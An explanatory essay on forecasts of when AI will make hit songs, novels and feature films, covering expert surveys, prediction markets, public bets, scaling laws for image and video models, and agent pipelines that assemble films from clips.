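Every respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability for each milestone. Half of them named the years by which they would give it a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half gave their probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The team then fitted a smooth curve, the gamma distribution, to each person's three points:

F(t) = (1 / Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) u^(k−1) e^(−u) du

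Here F(t) is the probability that the task is feasible within t years, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve end at 100%. The parameter θ stretches the curve along the time axis. The parameter k sets its shape: a low k makes the probability climb from the first year, while a high k holds it near zero for some time before it rises. The software picks the k and θ that come closest to the three points. Averaging the curves of all N respondents gives

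F̄(t) = (1/N) Σ F_i(t)

and the published date is the year in which F̄ reaches 50%.

The date when the averaged curve reaches 50% usually differs from the middle respondent's. For example, if three people have 50% dates 5, 10 and 50 years away, and each has the simplest gamma curve (k = 1), the averaged curve reaches 50% after 11.6 years. The middle answer is 10 years and the mean is about 22. People who answer "never" also push the date later, because they add almost nothing to the averaged curve. If a tenth of respondents say "never", the other respondents' curves have to average 56% before the overall average reaches 50%.

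The method matters most where people disagree most, and they disagreed enormously about the bestseller. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) lists the answers of one group of 15 respondents from 2016. Their 50% dates ranged from 10 to 90 years away, and the middle half ran from 12.5 to 50 years. So the 2016 survey has produced three dates for the same milestone. Alexander's middle answer is 2046, the averaged curve gives 2049, and Zhang and colleagues report 2059. Their own 2019 survey gave 2034. AI Impacts cautions that many of the questions had been reworded for the 2019 survey, so the earlier date may not reflect a change of mind.

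Forecasts also depend on whether a survey asks for years or for probabilities. The difference is clearest for a broader question about when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, respondents who named years put a 50% chance of this 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed dates put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues found later dates with the fixed-date question in all three rounds. They weight the two questions equally because they are logically equivalent and nobody knows which gives better forecasts.

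People with a settled view about songs or novels would be harder to sway. Alexander's list for 2016 contains another sign that many were guessing. For 15 of the 32 milestones, the median answer was 2026, exactly ten years ahead. Those milestones included assembling a Lego set, a robot running a five-kilometre race, and writing a Top 40 hit.

Alexander also scored the two early rounds as of 2023, with seemingly contradictory results. The 2016 respondents predicted six milestones too early and six too late. In the 2022 round, nine milestones arrived sooner than the median forecast and none arrived later. Eight of the nine arrived before the date by which respondents had given them even a 10% chance. Some had already been reached before the survey went out. For example, a program beat champion poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected that to happen in 2027.

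Alexander's explanation is that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, say five or ten for something of medium difficulty, and give much the same number whenever someone asks them. In the six years between the two rounds, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later, half the shift we would expect if people had simply repeated the same number of years. The date for a Top 40 song also moved three years later. If the explanation is right, the early agreement on 2026 or 2027 for songs is weak evidence, because ten years was the standard answer for anything that seemed hard but not absurd.

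Grace and colleagues published their final report in October 2025, but its newest answers were already two years old.

### A hit song in the slowest scenario

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, runs a newer group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers questions about AI progress at regular intervals. In 2025 the institute gave the panel slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the end of 2030. A capability counts only if it costs no more than a professional's pay for the same time and is about as reliable as the professional.

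Even in the slow scenario, AI can make a three-minute song that people rate as highly as a major label's release in a blind comparison. It can also write respectable short stories, but its full-length novels still need heavy rewriting to fix plot holes and inconsistent style. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The test for songs is people's preference, with no mention of experts, while novels are held to the standard of a literary jury.

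The average expert gave 23% to the rapid scenario and 28% to the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. The institute at first presented these figures as probabilities, but it had asked the panel what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

The expected share of the panel that will call progress rapid can differ greatly from the probability that most of the panel will. Suppose an expert is sure that AI will have made mixed progress and that 23% of a divided panel will call it rapid. That expert should answer 23%, although the probability that most of the panel calls it rapid is zero. Another expert thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that the whole panel calls it rapid, and that otherwise no one will. That expert may also answer 23%, as the average share across possible futures. Readers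 of the results can't tell which of these views an expert holds. After critics pointed this out, the institute changed its report in December 2025 to present the figures as expected shares of the panel's votes.

Neither version gives a separate forecast for novels or songs. The rapid scenario groups novels with new cancer treatments and software engineering beyond any human's, so a panellist could choose it because of those other advances while doubting that the novels will be good. Someone who doubts that AI songs will match a record label's by 2030 still has to choose one of three scenarios, and even the least ambitious includes a song of that quality.

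### Markets, bets and dated predictions

Other forecasters have made predictions about particular kinds of work. On the prediction market Manifold, users bet play money on whether AI will be able to make a complete, high-quality film from a prompt by early 2028. On the forecasting site Metaculus, users predict dates for *When will an original, wholly AI-generated feature film rank #1…?* (2022), which refers to the ranking on a popular streaming service. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, made two predictions about video for the end of 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser. In October 2025, Elon Musk made a prediction about the Grok models of his company xAI.

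| Forecaster | Due | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 31 December 2026 | From a one-paragraph prompt, a 4-minute video with at least two characters, "somewhat-coherent plot beats" and no glaring visual faults | about 80% yes |
| Cotra | 31 December 2026 | From a one-paragraph prompt, a film of over 10 minutes that Cotra can't easily tell from those that get into festivals | about 80% no |
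| Musk | end of 2026 | Grok makes a film that is at least watchable, with really good ones to follow in 2027 | yes |
| Marcus and Brundage | end of 2027 | AI does at least eight of ten tasks, two of which are Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays | Brundage yes, Marcus no |
| Manifold | early 2028 | A full film from a prompt, "more or less comparable to a big-budget studio film" | 26% in April 2026 |
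| Metaculus | no deadline | A wholly AI-generated feature ranks first on a popular streaming service | median June 2029 (173 forecasters, October 2025) |

The Metaculus forecasters disagreed widely. The middle half of their distribution runs from January 2027 to July 2038, and 5.4% of the distribution lies beyond 2199. Their milestone depends on what audiences watch on one platform, regardless of the film's quality or what critics think of it. An AI film could reach first place because people are curious about AI filmmaking, or fail to because the big services refuse to carry it.

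Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, with the money going to charity, so the bet is worth making only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks, so he could be less confident about the books and screenplays. AI could fail at both and he would still win, provided it manages everything else on the list, including Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. The two writing tasks also require little or no human involvement, which rules out most human-curated work.

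Musk didn't specify who would judge what is "watchable" or how long the work would have to be. Jeffrey Katzenberg, a co-founder of the DreamWorks studio, made a more measurable prediction in November 2023, that within three years a first-rate animated film would take less than 10% of the artists' labour it used to. The three years ended last month. Checking the prediction would require staffing figures from a finished film, and the result would show how many people a studio needs, not whether AI can make the film by itself.

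### The market on a film from one prompt

The Manifold question comes closest to the hardest milestone, producing a long work from a short request. Its example prompt is for a 120-minute crossover of Star Trek and Star Wars. The result need not "pass a full Turing Test as long as it's pretty good", and the system can be private if someone confirms that it exists. No expert panel will judge the result, so "pretty good" will be a matter of opinion.

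Traders have asked whether a language model that scripts the film, calls video generators and edits the result would count. One answered that it should, as long as a person could make one film with 20 seconds of prompting, or a thousand films with 20,000 seconds. Under that interpretation, a "yes" could come from scaling, a production pipeline or a new paradigm, and the price doesn't indicate which is most likely.

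The price was 38% in May 2025, 26% in April 2026 and 32% in June 2026. Between the first two dates, on 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by one trader, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI would wind down every product that used its video models, including the version for developers, and that ChatGPT would not offer video either.

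Some traders took this as a sign that the leading company saw no route to long, coherent video. Others thought the app cost too much to run, and one pointed out that nothing suggested OpenAI had stopped its research on video models. A trader who had sold on the news admitted they had been "a little hasty".

The fall in price needs less explaining than it seems to. With a fixed deadline, every month that passes without such a film uses up some of the time left. If the chance of success in any month is a constant λ, then with m months to go the price should be

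P = 1 − e^(−λm)

A price of 38% with 32 months left implies a λ of about 1.5% a month. At the same λ, the formula gives a price of 27% in April 2026, with 21 months left. The actual price was 26%, so the passage of time could account for the whole fall, without any effect from Sora. By June, the same λ would have given a price of about 25%, but the price had risen to 32%, which implies a λ of about 2% a month. On this reading, the traders were more optimistic about the technology at the end of the spring than they had been a year earlier.

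A constant chance is a crude assumption, though. Someone who expects the breakthrough in the last months of 2027 has no reason to lower the price much before then, so they would need another explanation for the fall to 26%. Sora is the obvious candidate.

One of the more sceptical traders, an AI, put the probability at 12 to 15% when the market price was 28.5%. It argued that the gap between a good clip and a feature film "is not a scaling problem", because a film needs a story that holds together for two hours, characters who develop, a director's sense of pace, and acting.

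The forecasting company FutureSearch analysed the same question in mid-2026 and called a "yes" highly improbable. It interprets the terms more strictly than the market does, requiring at least 90 minutes and no human curation. Its main argument is that one system has to deliver plot, consistent characters, pacing and professional sound all at once. These requirements aren't independent, since a system that can track a plot for two hours can probably track a cast as well. If each had a 60% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would therefore be higher than the 13% expected if they were independent.

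FutureSearch also pointed out that a single pass produced 8 to 20 seconds of video. By November the longest pass had reached 30 seconds, although a 120-minute film would still take 240 of them. FutureSearch's better evidence is that existing AI features needed thousands of manual generations and heavy editing, and critics still found fault with them. FutureSearch says it could be wrong if a big laboratory builds a pipeline that assembles a feature from a single prompt and shows it in private. It adds that the money is in tools for film-makers, who want to keep control. This is a good reason to expect that nobody will try very hard to build such a pipeline. That matters for the market because, unlike the researcher surveys, it counts only a system that exists.

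### AI songs in the charts

Claims that AI has already reached a milestone are most common in music. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", an AI-generated song credited to Breaking Rust, led Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart, and some headlines called it the number one country song in America. That chart counts only paid downloads, which few people still buy, and about 3,000 were enough for first place. At the usual price of $1.29, they cost less than $4,000, so one person could have bought enough to put the song there.

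The survey's Top 40, by contrast, normally means the top 40 places of the Billboard Hot 100, which combines streaming, radio play and sales across all genres. A song needs millions of streams a week to get there. "Walk My Walk" therefore doesn't meet the milestone. It shows only that some people will pay for an AI-generated country song.

Radio is a better test in one respect, because professional programmers choose songs they think will keep people listening. Xania Monet, an AI-generated singer whose lyrics are written by a woman in Mississippi, entered Billboard's Adult R&B Airplay chart at number 30, also in November 2025. But a human curated the work, and the chart covers only one radio format.

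In January 2026 a folk-pop song called "Jag vet, du är inte min", credited to a nonexistent artist named Jacub, topped Spotify's list of the most-played songs in Sweden. The body that compiles the official Swedish chart excluded it because it was mainly AI-generated. The song's makers, who work in music publishing, said that experienced songwriters had put a good deal of work into it. Even so, its success is far stronger evidence of popular appeal than 3,000 downloads. Sweden is a small market, and the survey specified the American chart, but the case suggests that an AI-generated recording can be good enough to become a national hit.

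It also makes the milestone harder to score. The survey question is whether a song is "good enough to reach" the Top 40, and once chart compilers start excluding AI music, a song's absence from the chart no longer shows that it wasn't good enough. Going by that wording, the Swedish song makes it reasonable to think that AI music is already good enough, at least when people select and edit it. If so, the 2016 respondents' averaged date of 2027 was slightly too late, and the 2023 respondents' date was later still.

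Chart position can't settle whether an AI song matches the work of a particular artist. That requires an origin test, in which experienced listeners compare a new AI song with new songs by the artist it copies. Popular imitations of famous voices don't count, because most of their listeners never take such a test, and a person often wrote and performed the song before software changed the voice. The averaged forecasts for this milestone fall in 2027 and 2028, so it isn't overdue yet. The forecast for an AI bestseller is later, at about 2030. Sales are a weak test too, because a famous name on the cover sells books regardless of the prose.

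### Cotra's two predictions in December

The deadline for Cotra's predictions is less than four weeks away. No video generator makes four minutes of video in a single pass, but the terms don't require that. They allow spending about as much on computing as it would cost to pay a person for the same job, and they don't rule out a pipeline that joins eight 30-second clips. If each clip has a 90% chance of being usable, all eight will be usable on the first attempt 43% of the time. A program that can recognise and replace bad clips would need about nine takes in total, on average.

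Cotra's wording rules out glaring faults such as a face that changes between shots, which users were still complaining about in November. The plot only has to be somewhat coherent, which is well within the ability of current language models. The prediction therefore looks likely to come true, if it hasn't already. For cases that are hard to test, Cotra proposed relying on friends who know the systems well, so the result may depend on which faults they find glaring.

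The prediction of failure also looks safe. A film of just over ten minutes needs at least 21 such clips, and it has to resemble work that a festival would select, so acting and pacing matter as well as stable faces. Cotra's test is fairly gentle, though, because its only judge is "not a film buff" and a festival programmer would be much harder to fool. If both predictions hold, AI will be able to make a coherent four-minute video from one prompt at the end of 2026, but not a ten-minute film that resembles a festival selection. The Manifold question requires a film twelve times as long as that, at a studio's standard, about a year later.

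## The case that scaling is enough

The gap between a coherent four-minute video and a festival film might close just because developers keep training larger models on more data. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress", though it also counts better algorithms and data as crucial. For generative media, the argument is that a model's error falls predictably as compute grows, and that visible faults disappear as the error falls. Supporters add that people have often been wrong when they said a fault would never go away without a new kind of AI.

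Scott Alexander, the blogger who scored the surveys of researchers, has bet money on that last claim. His Astral Codex Ten post *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* argues that there is no fundamental line between pattern-matching and understanding, and that a model only has to move "from matching shallow patterns to deeper patterns". On that view, a director's sense of pace is a deeper pattern than a well-drawn hand, and a big enough model would learn it too.

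### What ten times the compute buys

A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

For a diffusion model, L is the loss, the average squared error in the network's predictions. C is the compute, counted in arithmetic operations, and the exponent α sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows. L∞ is the loss that remains no matter how much compute is used. It exists because noise destroys information. Many different pictures could produce the same very noisy image, and even a perfect network can only predict their average.

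Liang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Diffusion Transformers*, trained text-to-image models on six budgets, from 10^17 to 6 × 10^18 operations. They found the best model size for each budget and fitted a curve with no floor:

L = 2.3943 · C^(−0.0273)

They then trained a model of about a billion parameters using 250 times the largest of those compute budgets, and its loss closely matched the prediction. They also fitted a curve for FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones (lower is better). Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.0273) = 0.94 and FID by 10^(−0.234) = 0.58.

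| Measure and setup | Exponent | Effect of 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, basic design | −0.0273 | 6% lower | about 100 billion times |
| Loss, cross-attention design | −0.0385 | 8% lower | about 66 million times |
| FID, detailed captions | −0.234 | 42% lower | 19 times |
| FID, sparse captions | −0.216 | 39% lower | 25 times |

Switching to cross-attention to feed the prompt into the network made each tenfold increase in compute improve results more, and so did replacing short tags on the training pictures with detailed descriptions. At 10^21 operations, the FID curves for the two kinds of caption imply that the detailed descriptions helped about as much as using 1.7 times the compute.

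Video follows similar curves. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), a team that included researchers from Kuaishou, the company behind Kling, fitted a scaling law to models of up to 260 million parameters. In *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*, they report that it predicted the loss of two larger models to within 0.15%. But the models were small and low-resolution, and the team measured only loss because there was no standard measure of video quality. Researchers also disagree about how much to enlarge a model as compute grows. For ten times the compute, Yin and colleagues' fit calls for a model 2.6 times as large, while *Chimera* (2026), which covers video at 180p, recommends one about 3.6 times as large.

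How much improvement remains depends on the floor, the loss that would remain at any scale, which is hard to estimate. In *Abra*, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained six image models of one design at the video company Luma AI, with budgets of up to 10^22 operations. Their fitted curve has a floor of 0.39 if it includes the smallest model and 0.005 if it leaves that model out. Both curves give a loss of about 0.60 at 10^22 operations, but only about a third of that loss is removable on the first curve, compared with nearly all of it on the second. For the next hundredfold increase in operations, the curves predict falls in loss of 5.5% and 6.2%, so even that very expensive experiment would barely distinguish them.

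### Why a lower loss can leave the faults in place

Loss is averaged over the whole picture, so it barely reflects small details that an expert may notice. If hands fill 1% of a picture and the error on hands halves, the total loss falls by only about 0.5%. A 6% fall could therefore include a large improvement in hands or none at all. Chickering and colleagues found that each noise level has its own exponent, and that improvement levels off early at some noise levels but continues at others. Layout and texture depend on different noise levels, so they may improve at different speeds.

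Proponents of scaling reply that steady improvement in average accuracy can make a visible fault disappear suddenly. If a model draws a shop sign with 20 letters and gets each letter right 90% of the time, independently, the whole sign is right 12% of the time. At 99% per letter, the whole sign is right 82% of the time, and at 99.9%, 98% of the time. Someone who looked only at whole signs would see years of gibberish followed by a breakthrough, even though the method had not changed.

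There is also some evidence that people notice the improvement. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper that introduced Stable Diffusion 3, reports that models with lower loss did better in human evaluations. Liang and colleagues found that scores from two programs that predict people's preferences rose steadily. But ratings of this kind, like arena votes, miss any flaw that all the models share. The automatic measures also conflict. When Chickering and colleagues calculated the ideal amount of training data per parameter under six quality measures, the results ranged from 121 to 294 tokens. They conclude that no single measure can define the best use of compute.

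The expert milestone depends on how the sensitivity of professional judges changes with compute, which none of these three teams measured. As a rough guess, suppose sensitivity falls in proportion to the square root of FID, since FID is a squared distance. An expert with a d′ of 2, who is right about 84% of the time on single works, would then be right 78% of the time after a tenfold increase in compute. Getting d′ down to 0.25, roughly the five-point margin of an equivalence test, would take about 50 million times the compute. The assumption is untested, and sudden improvements like the one with the sign could make this estimate far too pessimistic. But it illustrates how much the scaling argument depends on such improvements, since progress along the smooth curves alone is slow.

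### The bet on image composition

In June 2022 OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could usually draw every object in a prompt but often combined them wrongly, for example by putting lipstick on an astronaut instead of on the fox the astronaut was holding. Alexander guessed that "a slightly better language model" would solve most such problems. A commenter called Vitor replied that solving them required "an actual internal world model" and was probably as hard as achieving general intelligence, and the two bet $100.

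They agreed on five prompts:

- a stained-glass library scene in which a raven, perched on a woman's shoulder, has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
- an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick
- a pixel-art farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

On 1 June 2025, the best available generator would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle disputes. Robots could replace people in the images, because some generators would not produce images of humans.

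Alexander claimed victory after three months, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, citing the cat, llama and basketball pictures from Google's Imagen. Readers objected, so Surge AI, a data-labelling company, had its staff judge the images. They accepted only the cat, because the llama's bell looked more like a globe and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim.

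| Date | Model | Prompts satisfied | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 or 4 | Alexander; another blogger |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander and Gwern |

Forecasters expected the bet to be won sooner. Those who answered Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) put the chance of a win that 2023 at 90%, but it didn't happen. Chen's *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* reports that in the January 2024 check, nine of DALL-E 3's ten cat pictures passed, but the model still failed on bells on tails and keys in mouths. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gives the higher score for Imagen 3, accepting four prompts where Alexander accepted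 three.

GPT-4o then satisfied all five prompts at the first attempt. Vitor has since written, in the comments on Marcus's blog, that taking the best of ten images made the model's job too easy. That is a fair criticism of the terms, since a model with a 10% chance of getting each image right would have won about 77% of the time, but GPT-4o didn't need the extra attempts.

OpenAI's 2025 system card describes the winner, GPT-4o's image generator, as an autoregressive model built into ChatGPT, whereas DALL-E uses diffusion. Both the architecture and the training objective had changed, so the result doesn't meet the definition of scaling. It isn't a clear case of a new paradigm either, because autoregressive image models existed before the bet, and Imagen 3, a diffusion model, had already satisfied three prompts by Alexander's count. Vitor was wrong that the task needed something close to general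 intelligence. Alexander's original guess that it needed a better language model was fairly accurate, but he was not predicting that a bigger image network would be enough.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won his bet but denies that GPT-4o had mastered composition. The five prompts had been public for three years, long enough for them to enter the training data or for contractors to prepare similar examples. Marcus tried a new prompt with five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row, and it also failed a harder prompt from Alexander. But Marcus found that it could draw a nightclub scene in which a scientist balanced a red basketball on a blue frisbee, so it hadn't just memorised the five scenes.

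Marcus predicted that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. The counterexamples have at least become more elaborate. Willison (2026) describes a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a police car chases a horse riding an astronaut, who is riding a pelican on a bicycle. The model got the relations between them right and added an unrequested, legible road sign, but it gave the astronaut prehensile toes.

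### What removed the old faults

The evidence that scale helps is strongest for composition. Liang and colleagues increased only the compute, keeping the design and captions fixed, and scores rose steadily on GenEval, a benchmark that checks the number, colour and position of objects. Captions also mattered, since a network can hardly learn what "on its tail" means from pictures labelled "llama, desert". *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports that denser and more varied captions made pictures match their prompts better, and OpenAI titled its DALL-E 3 paper *Improving image generation with better captions*.

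Text inside generated images improved with a new architecture. Stable Diffusion 3 has separate weights for text and image tokens, with information flowing both ways between them, and its developers credit this design with better spelling and comprehension of prompts. Liang and colleagues point out that such systems often also process the prompt with several text encoders, including a large language model. The developers trained the design at several sizes and saw steady gains with size, so scale helped too, but they didn't attribute the better spelling to scale alone. Garbled text persists in video, where users were still complaining about shop signs last month.

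The cause of improvements in AI-generated hands is harder to identify. Stable Diffusion 2, from 2022, has 865 million parameters and uses an older kind of network called a U-Net. Qwen-Image, from 2025, has 20 billion and is a transformer, according to *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models* (2025). Qwen-Image is 23 times larger, but its architecture and text encoder are also different, so comparing the two models' hands can't isolate the effect of size. A fair test would compare how small and large versions of one design, trained on the same pictures, draw the same hands.

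Lip-synced sound did not come from scaling. A network trained on silent video can't learn to generate speech, however large it is, so developers had to add audio to the training data and change the network to denoise sound and picture together.

The record therefore supports the claim that ordinary engineering has removed most of the faults that critics called fundamental, but how much of that was due to scale is uncertain. Liang and colleagues write that models like Flux, a leading open image generator, are strong "largely because of their full recipe" of data, compute and architecture. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that gains in general-purpose AI increasingly come from post-training, though larger initial training runs still help. Alexander writes that the planning needed for very complex prompts might emerge from scaling, or that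 developers might add it by hand.

The list of failed "never" predictions is also less impressive than it looks, because it leaves out the ones that have not yet failed. For example, the prediction that no model will write a great film has held so far, so it isn't on the list.

### Is there enough human work to learn from?

Chickering and colleagues find that training image models is most efficient at about 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times the usual figure for language models. At that ratio, a 20-billion-parameter model would need 4 trillion tokens, or about 3.9 billion views of 512-by-512-pixel images.

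But those views can include repeats. At twice the ideal amount of training, their largest model was trained on its 100 million pictures nearly eight times, with a loss penalty of less than 0.5%. With eight passes, the 20-billion-parameter model would need about half a billion different pictures, well within the number on the web. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026), a scaling study of driving video, also notes that diffusion often beats autoregression when data is scarce.

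These results answer the objection for pictures in general, but not for excellent ones. *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* reports that the quality and diversity of the training set matter more than its size. Developers can finish training on a small set of the best work, but then they rely on post-training to supply the expertise. The problem is worst for feature films, because there are only hundreds of thousands of them and only a minority are good. A model that learned from whole films would have far fewer examples than any image model gets.

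### The cost of a film in one pass

Yin and colleagues give the training compute per token as

C_token = ¾ · N · (7 + n/d)

where N is the number of parameters, n the number of tokens in the clip and d the width of the network. The term n/d comes from comparing every patch with every other. For a 30-second clip of 1.5 million patches and a width of 5,000, it is 300, so it already dwarfs the 7. A 90-minute film has 180 times as many patches, and each costs about 176 times as much to process. The total is about 32,000 times the cost of one clip.

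If prices rose in proportion, MAGI-2's 15 yuan per clip would become about 480,000 yuan for the film, a small sum for a studio. Training would be the main difficulty, because the same multiple would apply to every full-length example and the patches would have to fit in memory. Engineers can avoid most of the computation by connecting each patch to only part of the film. But this changes the architecture and risks losing the links between distant scenes that a single pass was supposed to preserve.

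### Slower growth in compute

According to Epoch AI, the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A tenfold increase now takes two and a half years, compared with 15 months at the 2023 rate. If the training compute of image models grows 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2030, it will rise about 39-fold, and Liang and colleagues' curves predict a loss 10% lower and an FID 58% lower than today's.

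The leading companies are growing faster than the average. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. It also finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But companies may use little of this compute for film. OpenAI closed Sora while its total compute was growing. Money may also become a constraint. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

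Supporters of scaling can answer that raw compute understates progress, because each unit of compute now achieves more. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates for language models that range from about threefold to a thousandfold, depending on the test and performance level. If video generation followed the 13-fold trend, the 480,000-yuan film would cost about 37,000 yuan a year later.

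But part of that fall comes from better algorithms, which are not strictly scaling. The fall is also in the cost of matching a score that an earlier model has already reached, and no model has yet made the film. Cheaper generation helps sooner in a system that makes many short clips and discards the bad ones.

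## The case that existing models need assembling, not replacing

A production pipeline is built around software that makes many short clips and discards the bad ones. Advocates of pipelines think the clips are already good enough, that long works fail for lack of planning, memory and checking, and that language models can supply all three. Google's web page for Co-Director, a pipeline from April 2026, describes most video tools as great at a single "cool shot" but weak at telling a consistent story. In September, Google Research's *Automating coherent long-form video generation* presented this line of work as a way to prevent drift and "cascading failures", in which an early mistake spoils what comes after it.

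People already assemble AI clips into films by hand. *Co-Director* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's film projects with the director Darren Aronofsky, which had a creative team of 200. If a team that size can make a film from AI clips, much of the difficulty lies outside the video generator. How much of the team's work can software do?

### From a request to a finished film

The Chinese retailer JD published one of the more complete pipelines, the Director Agent, in August (Duan, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Long-Horizon Audio-Visual Generation for Persistent Stories and Interactive Worlds*). A language model expands a short request into a whole screenplay before any video exists, and writes a profile that fixes each recurring character's identity, appearance, wardrobe and voice. The profile separates lasting facts from temporary ones, so a character keeps the same coat from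 shot to shot, but a wet sleeve doesn't stay wet.

The shot list comes next. The planner marks whether each shot after the first moves to a new scene, shows the same scene from another angle, or continues the same action. If the scene is new, the generator receives nothing of the old one. If only the angle changes, it receives a frame showing the layout of the room, and if the action continues, it receives the exact last frame of the previous shot. The language model then expands each shot into a detailed prompt covering story, picture, camera, sound and the order of events.

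Before generating a shot, the software looks up an approved picture and voice sample of each character in it and passes them to the generator. A character who has been off screen for several minutes can therefore return with the same face, even though the generator no longer has the earlier footage as input.

The user then reviews each shot and can describe any fault, and the software rewrites the prompt or swaps the reference and regenerates only that shot. In automatic mode a "default policy" replaces the user, though Duan and colleagues describe it in much less detail. Once a shot passes, a model that reads both images and text proposes frames from it for the memory. Rejected shots never enter the memory, which stops their faults from spreading. Finally, the software joins the shots in screenplay order. This is a limited form of editing, since a human editor would also trim shots, reorder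 them and drop scenes that don't work.

Duan and colleagues tested JD's system on 100 stories totaling 3,000 shots. It beat seven other systems on six of seven automatic measures, including consistency of faces and voices. Viewers also compared it with HappyOyster, which generates long video directly from a script. They preferred JD's system for following the story in 39% of comparisons and HappyOyster in 18%, and saw little difference in the rest. On keeping characters the same, 60% of comparisons were ties. Neither test included films made by people.

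JD's system also isn't purely an assembly of existing parts, because the company trained its generator to use the memory, using groups of clips that show one character in different scenes. The results don't separate that training's contribution to the improvement from the Director Agent's.

### An algorithm for choosing creative directions

Co-Director has similar stages, but it also makes the whole work several times in different styles. It chooses from 36 combinations of three creative strategies, three narrative modes and four visual styles. For example, an advert could appeal to the viewer's lifestyle through a small drama with slow camera work and orchestral music.

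Trying all 36 would be expensive, so Co-Director treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. It uses an algorithm called UCB1, which in its standard form picks the option with the highest value of

x̄ + √(2 ln t / n)

Here x̄ is the option's average score so far, n is how often the algorithm has tried it, and t is the total number of trials. The first term favours options that have scored well, and the second favours those the algorithm has rarely tried. Co-Director scores strategy, narrative mode and visual style separately, so a badly chosen style doesn't count against a good story.

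Co-Director makes only four complete versions, barely enough to try each visual style once, so a language model gives the styles starting scores based on the product and the audience. Removing these scores lowered the average result from 79.0 to 77.3 out of 100, while removing the review of keyframes, the still images from which the clips begin, lowered it to 71.5. Catching mistakes in still images seems to have mattered more than the initial guess about style.

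Song and colleagues evaluated the system on briefs for fictional products. Each finished advert had four shots and lasted 12 seconds, so the test reveals little about feature films. Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged the results:

| System | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Veo 3.1, the generator alone | 63.6 |
| Basic pipeline, one version | 68.5 |
| Random creative directions, best of four versions | 75.7 |
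| Co-Director, best of four versions | 81.4 |

More than half of the gain over the basic pipeline came without the bandit. Gemini 3 Pro, the software judge, is also the language model inside Co-Director, so its scores may be biased toward the pipeline's choices. Human raters also scored Co-Director above Veo alone, at 3.96 against 3.71 on a scale from 1 to 5, but that gap is about 6% of the scale, compared with 18% for Gemini. Gemini scored MovieAgent, an older pipeline running on the same models, slightly above Veo alone, while people scored it well below, at 3.22.

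### What happens when another team runs the test

Other pipelines have also outperformed rivals in their developers' own tests. *A²RD* (Do, Song and colleagues, 2026) keeps a written record of where everyone is and how the camera moves, and corrects each segment before starting the next. It reports up to 30% better consistency than rival methods on videos of one to ten minutes. *ViMax* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) maps which camera views depend on one another and generates them in order of dependence. In its comparisons on 35 stories, people chose ViMax over Veo 3.1 alone about 75% of the time.

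Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VOL-Agent*, then ran several of these pipelines on one generator, MiniMax-H3. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored the results out of 5:

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| ViMax | 3.15 |
| MiniMax-H3 alone | 3.28 |
| A²RD | 3.29 |
| Co-Director | 3.30 |
| CineCrew, the best of the earlier pipelines | 3.48 |
| Seedance 2.0-fast alone, a stronger generator | 3.71 |
| VOL-Agent | 3.75 |
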